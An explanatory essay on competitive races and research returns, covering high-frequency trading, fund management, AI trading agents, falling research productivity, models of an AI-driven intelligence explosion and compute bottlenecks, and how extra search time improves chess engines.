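Foreknowledge can be useful to everyone when people can still change what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more units next year, but must choose a crop suited to either good or bad weather. If everyone knows that the weather will be good, they all choose the good-weather crop. But someone who alone knows this still chooses the bad-weather crop. Although that crop will be useless, growing it is profitable because at the old prices a promise of 2.5 units in bad weather sells for 1.25, while the same promise for good weather sells for only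 0.75.

Traders have a reason to share what they know after placing their trades, since they profit when the price moves. This can help others plan better. The benefit to society depends on whether the news arrives early enough to change decisions, and a lead of a few thousandths of a second is unlikely to help a farmer or a manufacturer.

### Races lasting millionths of a second

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies traders who compete on speed. Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through either a futures contract or a fund that follows the index. The prices of the two normally move together, but not over a millisecond. When one price rises, a trader who is fast enough can buy the other asset before its price catches up.

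The median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank. Faster trading closed the gaps sooner but did not make them less profitable, so traders had to keep getting faster to earn the same reward. As in the simple Tullock contest, they spent resources competing for a prize that their efforts did not enlarge.

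Budish and colleagues put the value of the trade between the futures contract and the fund at about $75 million a year, but that is only one pair of assets. Measuring the whole race was difficult because ordinary market data record orders that succeed and omit those that fail. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion in total, including failed attempts to trade or to withdraw an offer. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

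The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). About 4% of the time, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later, but random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later.

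Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses. One would expect this when decisiveness is very high, since a firm that is always slightly too slow has little reason to compete.

Other investors pay for the races indirectly. A trader who offers to buy or sell at a stated price risks a faster firm accepting the offer just after the price becomes outdated. To cover such losses, traders make their offers slightly worse for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside them, or about 53p on a £10,000 trade. They also estimate that removing races would reduce the cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%.

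The researchers estimate that races for shares were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion under other reasonable definitions of a race. They extrapolated this from nine weeks of data from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London figures. It also measures what firms could win rather than how much was wasted, which depends on what they spent on microwave links, special hardware and skilled staff.

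Overall, electronic trading has made it cheaper to buy and sell shares, so the remedy need not be slower computers. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of a few microseconds would then rarely matter, and traders would have to compete on price.

### Skilled managers and ordinary returns

Most professionally managed funds do not beat the market, which is puzzling if research pays. In 2004, Jonathan Berk and Richard Green offered an explanation that holds even if managers are skilled. Suppose a manager can find bargains worth £10 million a year, however large the fund is, and charges a 1% fee. In a £200 million fund, the bargains add 5% to the return, so investors beat the market by 4% after the fee.

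Investors notice this record and put in more money. When the fund reaches £1 billion, the bargains add only 1%, which just covers the fee. Investors now earn the same as the market, so they stop adding money. The manager is as skilled as before and collects £10 million a year in fees instead of £2 million. In this account, competition between investors lets the manager keep the whole return on their own cognition.

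The main objection is that investors seem to do worse than the model predicts. In 2010, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that actively managed American share funds, taken together, performed about as well as the market before costs and worse after them. If investors moved their money as sensibly as Berk and Green assumed, they should have matched the market after costs. Some managers may still be skilled, but many investors apparently pay managers who are not.

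### Traders without intelligence

A market may also work well when its traders hardly think. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published simulations in which computer traders made random offers. Each buyer had a set value for a unit and each seller had a set cost, and the rules stopped them from trading at a loss. These "zero-intelligence" traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders in the same kind of market.

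This suggests that a market's rules can produce much of what people attribute to clever traders. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random traders' prices settle near the theoretical equilibrium only for some patterns of supply and demand. For other patterns, traders need at least a simple way to learn from past offers.

Gode and Sunder also measured the traders' combined gains. A trader who bargains well may take a larger share of those gains even if the total cannot grow. Each trader already knew what a unit was worth to it, so unlike Grossman and Stiglitz's traders, it didn't have to work out the value from other people's trades.

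### AI agents that learn from prices

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can combine their private information by trading. Three AI agents traded shares that paid £1 if the answer to a question was yes and nothing if it was no. Each agent had private clues, and together the clues settled the answer.

In the easiest version, the answer was yes if at least two of three clues were positive, and each agent saw one clue. An agent with a positive clue should estimate a 75% chance of yes and move the price to 0.75. The next agent can infer from this price that the first clue was positive, since a negative one would have led to 0.25. If its own clue is also positive, the answer must be yes, and it should move the price to 1.

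In the hardest version, each agent saw two of the three clues, and the answer was yes only if exactly two were positive. All three were positive, so the first two agents should both choose a price of 0.5, and the third has to deduce the answer from their uncertainty.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models of very different ability. The median market's probability for the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. This resembles human performance, since people in similar experiments rarely reason more than two steps ahead about what others know.

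Teams with higher scores on a general index of AI ability did not have a noticeably more accurate median market, but in the worst markets they less often became almost certain of the wrong answer. Median accuracy in the easier versions was already close to its maximum, but in the hardest version it had plenty of room to improve.

Higher ability raised an agent's profit mainly when the other agents did not have it too. By Galanis's estimates, raising one agent's score by 10 points would increase its profit by about £104 and cost each of the other two £37. If all three scores rose by 10 points, each agent would gain only about £31. The £31 figure is the least certain because it is a small difference between two larger effects. The agents started each market with £1,000 and lost £46 on average, so an improvement often meant a smaller loss rather than a profit.

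In April, Galanis repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the second-easiest version, all their markets ended close to the truth, up from 69% in January. In the hardest, only 17% did, compared with 19% before. The share of markets that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. A price near 0.5 protects traders from large losses but does not help anyone who looks at it to learn the answer. Stronger models released since then may be able to reason further.

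### Language models with money to invest

So far, there is little evidence that language models can beat real markets on their own. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. They showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. A second group, which traded mostly with simulated money from June to August 2026, showed no such ability either and lost money.

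The results are similar in other markets. *LiveOption* (2026) tests agents on trading options, which are contracts whose value depends on the future price of another asset. Typical returns were negative in every task. In a live contest described in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), agents each traded American shares with $10,000 of simulated money. Models that could explain finance well often failed to act on important events.

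Sometimes an agent does worse because it trades more. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested trading agents by replaying past prediction markets. A simple rule based on recent prices made money, while an agent using GPT-4.1 nano lost more than one that traded at random, mainly because the random agent traded little. GPT-4.1 nano is a small, old model, so this is weak evidence about current models.

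Luck makes it difficult to compare the returns of trading models. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested agents on three past periods in the American stock market: a rally, a long decline and a crash. Returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If those differences follow a bell curve, it would take about 170 runs of each model to reliably detect a one-point difference in their true returns.

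In Wang's tests, agents read the news and bought the shares with the most positive headlines, but they earned just as much without the headlines. The paper's title refers to the difference between beta, the return from exposure to general market movements, and alpha, the return from choosing investments well.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that gained 34.5% in simulated trading between March and August 2026, while a fund that follows the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. However, the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence about the language models the system was built to use. The account also fell further from its peak than the fund did.

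AI may be more profitable as a tool for professional investors. Galanis cites research by Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2–4% more a year than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk. Better-run funds may adopt new tools sooner, which could explain some of the difference. If the tools explain it, Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that the difference should shrink as more funds use them to find the same information.

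## Research productivity, from computer chips to AI

Much of what traders pay to learn is foreknowledge, which benefits them mainly at the expense of other traders. Research laboratories aim for discovery, and a better crop or drug benefits people outside the contest to develop it, so research can have a positive joint return even when rivals race each other. But discoveries may get harder to make once researchers have made the easy ones. Economists have measured how much extra research it takes to maintain the same rate of progress, and forecasters now use the economists' equations to ask what would happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI.

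### Eighteen times as many researchers

Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. If 100 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and the same 2% now takes 400, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated research productivity for computer chips, crops, medicine and a large sample of companies. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a university degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field starts to hire less talented people at lower pay, each counts as less than one researcher.

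The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or about 35% growth a year. That rate hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which companies' research is counted. For the industry as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was a tiny company in 1971, so that figure probably reflects its growth more than changes in chip research. The blog Nintil rechecked the data using only the manufacturer TSMC and suppliers of chip-making equipment, to separate the work of fitting more transistors onto chips from the work of designing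 them. Research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, and adjusting for inflation instead of wages made little difference.

Other fields show a similar pattern, though not always as strongly.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
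| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2007 | 9-fold | 11-fold |
| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved, cancer | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

The crop figures count only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on weeds and pests, research productivity falls less, and for cotton it rises. Productivity in drug research recovered somewhat after 2007, which reduced the overall fall to 5-fold by 2014.

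For diseases, the researchers measured effort by the number of scientific publications. The fall in cancer research productivity is small by this measure, but almost 5-fold if only publications on clinical trials count. In 1985, each clinical trial publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 with just over one. The disease figures are the weakest in the table, because scientists may publish more papers without doing more research. Productivity in cancer research had also risen until the mid-1980s, so the result depends on the starting year.

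Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies sampled, by about 10% a year on average. According to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a summary from Stanford University, the same growth takes 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier. The company data measure progress by growth in sales, stock market value and employment. A firm can also achieve this growth by taking customers from a rival, so the data measure new ideas less directly than transistors or crop yields do.

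Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen across the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and its productivity has fallen 41-fold. Economy-wide productivity could have held steady, even while falling in every field, if people had kept progress as easy as ever by moving to new fields when new ideas became harder to find in old ones, for example from steam engines to electricity and then to semiconductors.

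### Percentages or transistors

The economist Brad DeLong thinks these calculations measure progress the wrong way. In *Must-Read* (DeLong 2017), a short response to a draft that estimated chip research had grown 25-fold, he points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did, with 25 times as many researchers. By that measure, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive.

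Bloom and colleagues accept that percentages are a convention, and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But using percentages cannot explain all their results. Research productivity also fell when they measured drug research by the number of approvals and disease research by years of life, without converting either to a percentage.

Nintil concludes that steady progress from ever-growing effort may be normal, since the trend goes back to the 1930s. If so, the trend would be weak evidence that science has recently gone wrong, but a fixed number of researchers still could not sustain the same percentage growth.

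A firm deciding whether to hire has to compare the cost of a researcher with what the improvement is worth, so its returns can rise even as research productivity falls. Suppose a doubling in performance once took 10 researchers and brought in profits equal to 20 salaries. Now it takes 180 researchers, but the market is 30 times larger, so profits equal 600 salaries. Research productivity has fallen 18-fold, but the firm now earns about 3.3 salaries for each one it pays, up from 2.

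### Why firms keep paying

A larger market is one reason to keep hiring researchers. Competition is another, because a chip maker that stops improving its chips will lose customers to rivals. Suppose a project costs 80, creates only 30 in new value, and takes 70 in profits from a competitor. The firm gets 100 for its 80, so it goes ahead, although the two firms and their customers together end up 50 poorer.

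Competition also leads firms to duplicate each other's work. Two laboratories that solve the same problem a week apart have used twice the effort for one solution. Economists allow for this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output of ideas. Bloom and colleagues ignore duplication in their main figures but test its possible effect. In one test, they assume that doubling the researchers raises output by only 68%. The 18-fold rise in chip research would then count as a rise of about 9-fold, and research productivity would have fallen about 9-fold rather than 18-fold.

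Spillovers work in the opposite direction, because rivals can learn from a discovery without paying for it. If a project costs 80 and creates 120 in value, but rivals capture half the value, the firm gets only 60 and does not pursue it. Private returns on research can therefore be too high or too low from society's point of view, and the same industry may have projects of both kinds.

Nintil's comparison of Intel with its smaller rival AMD may illustrate spillovers. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold and AMD 2.4-fold. Yet from 2016 to 2020, AMD's score on a test of processor speed rose about sixfold, while Intel's rose by half. AMD started far behind and may have benefited from what Intel had worked out. It had also outsourced its manufacturing to TSMC, so its research budget excludes much of the research behind its chips.

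Bloom and colleagues note that spillovers from other fields would not explain the decline they found in research productivity. When a discovery elsewhere in materials science helps chip makers, the chip makers' own research looks more productive than it is. Such help could create a false decline only if it shrank over time, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it did.

### When AI does the research

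The standard way to describe all this is an idea production function, an equation that links progress to research effort and to what researchers have already found:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

- A is the level of technology, such as the density of chips or the quality of AI software.
- S is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many make twice the progress. Below 1, some of the extra effort is duplication.
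- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, they never do. At 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the same researchers can achieve.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

If β is above 0 and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows. To keep growth steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Technology then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r.

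Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of effort, was roughly 5 for chips. Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year, while research effort on corn grew by between 4% and 8% a year depending on which research is counted, which puts r between 0.2 and 0.4. Research productivity fell steeply in both cases, but each doubling of effort produced far more progress in chips.

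Better seeds and denser chips do not by themselves add to the research effort that improves them, so human research effort grows slowly, by less than 5% a year worldwide according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If AI systems did all the research on AI software, better software would also mean more or better researchers.

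Suppose the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software, so that S = k × A for some constant k. This happens, for example, if twice as efficient software lets a laboratory run twice as many copies on the same chips. Putting k × A in place of S gives

growth rate of A = α × k^λ × A^(λ−β).

Technology now appears only once, with the exponent λ − β. As technology improves, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The change happens at r = 1, where λ equals β. The table shows the time between doublings when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

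| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 41 months. This is impossible because physics limits how good software can get on a given set of chips, and r would have to fall below 1 before software reached that limit. The equation can therefore describe how an acceleration starts but not how far it goes.

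### Estimates from three fields of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They defined software quality by the computation needed to train a model to a given performance. If this year's methods need a third as much computation as last year's, software quality has tripled. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort.

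The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. For computer vision, the estimate is 1.26, with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 0.73 and 2.09 if the model is right. The corresponding range for reinforcement learning is 0.38 to 2.71. The estimate for language models is 1.89, and their range, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1.

Paper counts are a rough measure of effort, and they leave out contributions from neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, rather than a record of how quality changed from year to year, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

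Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another method, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computation after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computation 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language model software roughly tripled each year. They inferred from the company's spending that computation accounts for about two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third. Total input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, so r is about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. If research effort has grown more slowly in universities, as Ho and Whitfill think, including it would raise r.

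*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) works out what the estimates based on paper counts would imply if AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

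The 17-month figure is less certain than the estimate of r, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold increase would take about 32 months. Ho and Whitfill warn that their data don't determine λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, since it means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress.

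Chan and colleagues discuss why estimates of r may be too high or too low. Computation grew very quickly in the years the data cover, and if some of the progress credited to researchers depended on that growth, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools, and counting those would raise r. Treating better software as more researchers may also be inaccurate, because even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

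Their calculation describes full automation, which AI companies have not reached. Anthropic reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains are not yet large enough to set off a self-sustaining acceleration, but are probably getting close. They conclude that one is possible and that governments should prepare for it. Whether it would allow one company or AI system to dominate the others is a separate question.

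### Enough researchers but too few experiments

An AI system can add researchers by copying itself, but it cannot copy the chips they need for experiments. Suppose research input follows a formula in which computation and labour can partly replace each other, with the proportions that Ho and Whitfill inferred for OpenAI. Doubling both would double research input, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 26%. The value of r that matters for an acceleration then falls by two-thirds, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. On these assumptions, progress would slow down.

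The result depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computation, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a laboratory can keep making progress by adding researchers even if its computation stays fixed. If it is below 1, the fixed computation limits how fast research can go, no matter how many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In their first model, the laboratories used 2.58% more computation per employee for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computation. An elasticity of 2.58 means the two inputs are good substitutes, so an acceleration would be possible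 if r is above 1.

In the other model, researchers need experiments on nearly the same scale as the largest current systems. If a laboratory has 100 times as much computation for research but its largest model also takes 100 times as much to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment has become more expensive even though the price of computation has fallen. On this view, the laboratories kept spending more on experiments because they had no alternative. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers are useless without more experiments, and vice versa.

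In that case, AI researchers could not produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if r were very high, unless ideas became easier to find as technology improved. But then a constant number of human researchers could also produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

It is hard to say which model is better. The one with large experiments seems closer to how AI research works, and if raw computation were the right input, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. But its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research to training computation only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They also had only 27 observations, each covering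 one company in one year, and estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

Researchers could also come to need fewer large experiments. If they learn to predict from small tests what will work in a large model, the same chips will support many more useful experiments. Chan and colleagues say that some such predictions are already possible and that more research might improve them.

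Even a firm bottleneck allows a large temporary acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay with almost the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, considers a moderately strong bottleneck, with an elasticity of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. In a comment on the essay, its author accepts an argument that the bottleneck may be weaker, because the ratio of researchers to computation has changed enormously over the years without a shortage of either halting research. The author adds that this argument is less convincing if the scarce input is large experiments rather than raw computation.

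### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Most of these calculations treat better AI as a larger number of identical researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this would mean enough first-year students could match a leading AI researcher. His model separates efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computation) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all).

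Suppose AI research consists of ten tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do nine. If AI only becomes more efficient at those nine, the speed of the people doing the tenth soon limits overall progress. If AI learns the tenth but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and the AI workforce does not grow, even as ideas get harder to find. A lasting acceleration therefore needs fast enough progress in both efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do, and Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each.

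He estimates that AI's efficiency, meaning the work it can do with the same computation, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold.

He bases his measure of capability on the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled every 131 days. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to more computation. From the lengths of a set of test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting r is 3.45.

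Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for the inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not. He does not regard the 49% as the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Better data on efficiency would help most, since learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulation.

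The model excludes by design the computation needed for experiments, so it can't be used to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two answers. It also assumes that all efficiency gains come from staff growth. If I replace staff growth with the growth in total research input that Ho and Whitfill's figures imply, the estimate for efficiency drops from 1.07 to about 0.8.

### More code, few more releases

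Software development shows more directly what happens when AI speeds up one part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier.

The main measure of coding activity was the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The total gain was 140% with agents that write code alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished releases by 30%.

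The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without those agents, the comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

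Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. With that elasticity, in a simple case where code and review matter equally, unlimited code would raise output by only 26% if the amount of review stayed the same.

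The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just before starting a busy project. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They also found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption. The bottleneck may ease as AI takes over more of the reviewing and testing, so the figures describe the tools and habits of 2022 to early 2026 rather than a permanent limit.

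AI laboratories can use a better program themselves without finding customers for it, but most software developers need people to want what they release. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. Users also have limited time, so a successful app may take much of its audience from its rivals.

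## What extra search buys a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that chooses its moves by searching through possible moves and replies and estimating how good the resulting positions are. With twice as much time, it can examine about twice as many positions. Programmers can measure quite precisely what the extra search adds by having an engine play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has less time.

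The number of possible positions multiplies with every move a chess engine looks ahead, so doubling its search time less than doubles its depth. In *Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, Stockfish 17 examined 0.6 million positions to search 20 half-moves deep from the start of a game, 6 million for 30 and 41 million for 40. Each doubling of the positions examined added three or four half-moves. Stockfish 10 needed 10 billion positions to reach a depth of 40, because older versions rule out fewer moves early.

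### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is D points above an opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points give 76% and 400 points give 91%. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* puts the last case as odds of ten to one. An average score of 64% could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

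The Elo formula is Tullock's contest formula in another form. If each player's strength is 10^(rating/400), a player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A gain of 120 points doubles a player's strength. So if doubling an engine's time adds 120 points, the decisiveness d of extra time is 1, and if it adds 60, d is 0.5.

### What each doubling adds

In Rebel's *Time odds matches* (2021), each of 11 engines played a copy of itself that had twice the time. The table shows how many Elo points the extra time added for five of them.

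| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws at 8 v 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

For Fruit, d stayed close to 1 throughout, while for Stockfish 14 it fell from about 0.3 to 0.2. The rise from 15 to 24 points is probably chance. Stockfish 14 scored 67% with sixteen times as much time as its opponent, and Fruit scored the same with only twice as much.

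Strong engines may gain less because they evaluate positions better and so depend less on looking ahead. Stockfish 11, which evaluates positions with handwritten rules, gained more than twice as much from each doubling of search as Stockfish 14, which uses a neural network. But strong engines also make fewer mistakes, and an engine given more time than its copy can win only if the copy makes one.

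A later test by the Stockfish developers helps distinguish between these explanations. They matched version 17 against version 14 and played each opening twice, with colours swapped. Some openings were balanced, and others gave one side a large advantage, which makes draws less likely. The table shows version 17's lead in Elo points.

| Time per game | Openings | Equal time | Version 14 has 4 times as long | Version 14 has 8 times as long |
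|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 108 | 11 | −15 |
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 165 | 42 | −18 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 72 | 19 | 7 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 46 |

In the 60-second games from balanced openings, version 14 gained about 26 points from each of the first two doublings of its time and only 12 from the third. From unbalanced openings, it gained about 40 from each of the three. Much of the decline in balanced games therefore seems to come from draws. When version 14 had eight times as long, 92% of the pairs of games ended level. But extra time also became less useful in the unbalanced games, where a doubling added about 60 points in short games and 40 in longer ones.

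Better chess software is harder to match with extra time alone when games are longer. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 14 needs about six times as long to equal version 17 in 10-second games, but 16 times as long in 60-second games.

Better software also adds fewer rating points when engines have more time. From version 10 in 2018 to version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish's rating rose by 424 points at the shortest of three time limits but by 272 at the longest, according to the Computer Chess Index (2026). The announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a further gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

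### When sound play ends in a draw

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If so, even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. Suppose the weaker player makes a losing mistake in 20% of games, and the stronger player wins all of those games and draws the rest. The stronger player scores 60%, a lead of 70 Elo points. If the weaker player makes such a mistake in only 2% of games, the lead cannot exceed 7 points, however much deeper the stronger player searches.

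Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, seems to be close to this ceiling. In the world championship final of 2020–22, one game was decided by a clerical error and one player apparently forfeited nearly all their games. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), all but one of the other 120 games were drawn. The winner, Jon Edwards, spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game and failed. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he writes that strong events now regularly end without a win.

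In the November 2025 forum post *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski reported two 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a development version. When each side had a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98% of games were draws, and when the time was doubled, all of them were. Uski declared chess solved, but others on the forum objected that a hundred draws are not a proof. The two versions may also have the same weaknesses and so fail to exploit each other's mistakes.

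The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship choose risky, unbalanced openings to avoid draws. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100 games of the final that ended in February 2019, but only 36 in the final of early 2026. Stockfish won the 2026 final by 41 wins to 23, a lead of about 63 Elo points, but many of the wins on both sides may owe more to the opening than to better play.

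### Training or search in the game of Hex

It is hard to tell how far a chess engine is from perfect play. The board game Hex is easier to study because an older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Two players take turns placing tokens, the first to connect their two sides of the board wins, and the game cannot end in a draw.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns only by playing against itself. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games to rate them.

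A network needed a minimum amount of training to do better than random play. Beyond that, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, until the best networks matched MoHex and could not improve any further. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

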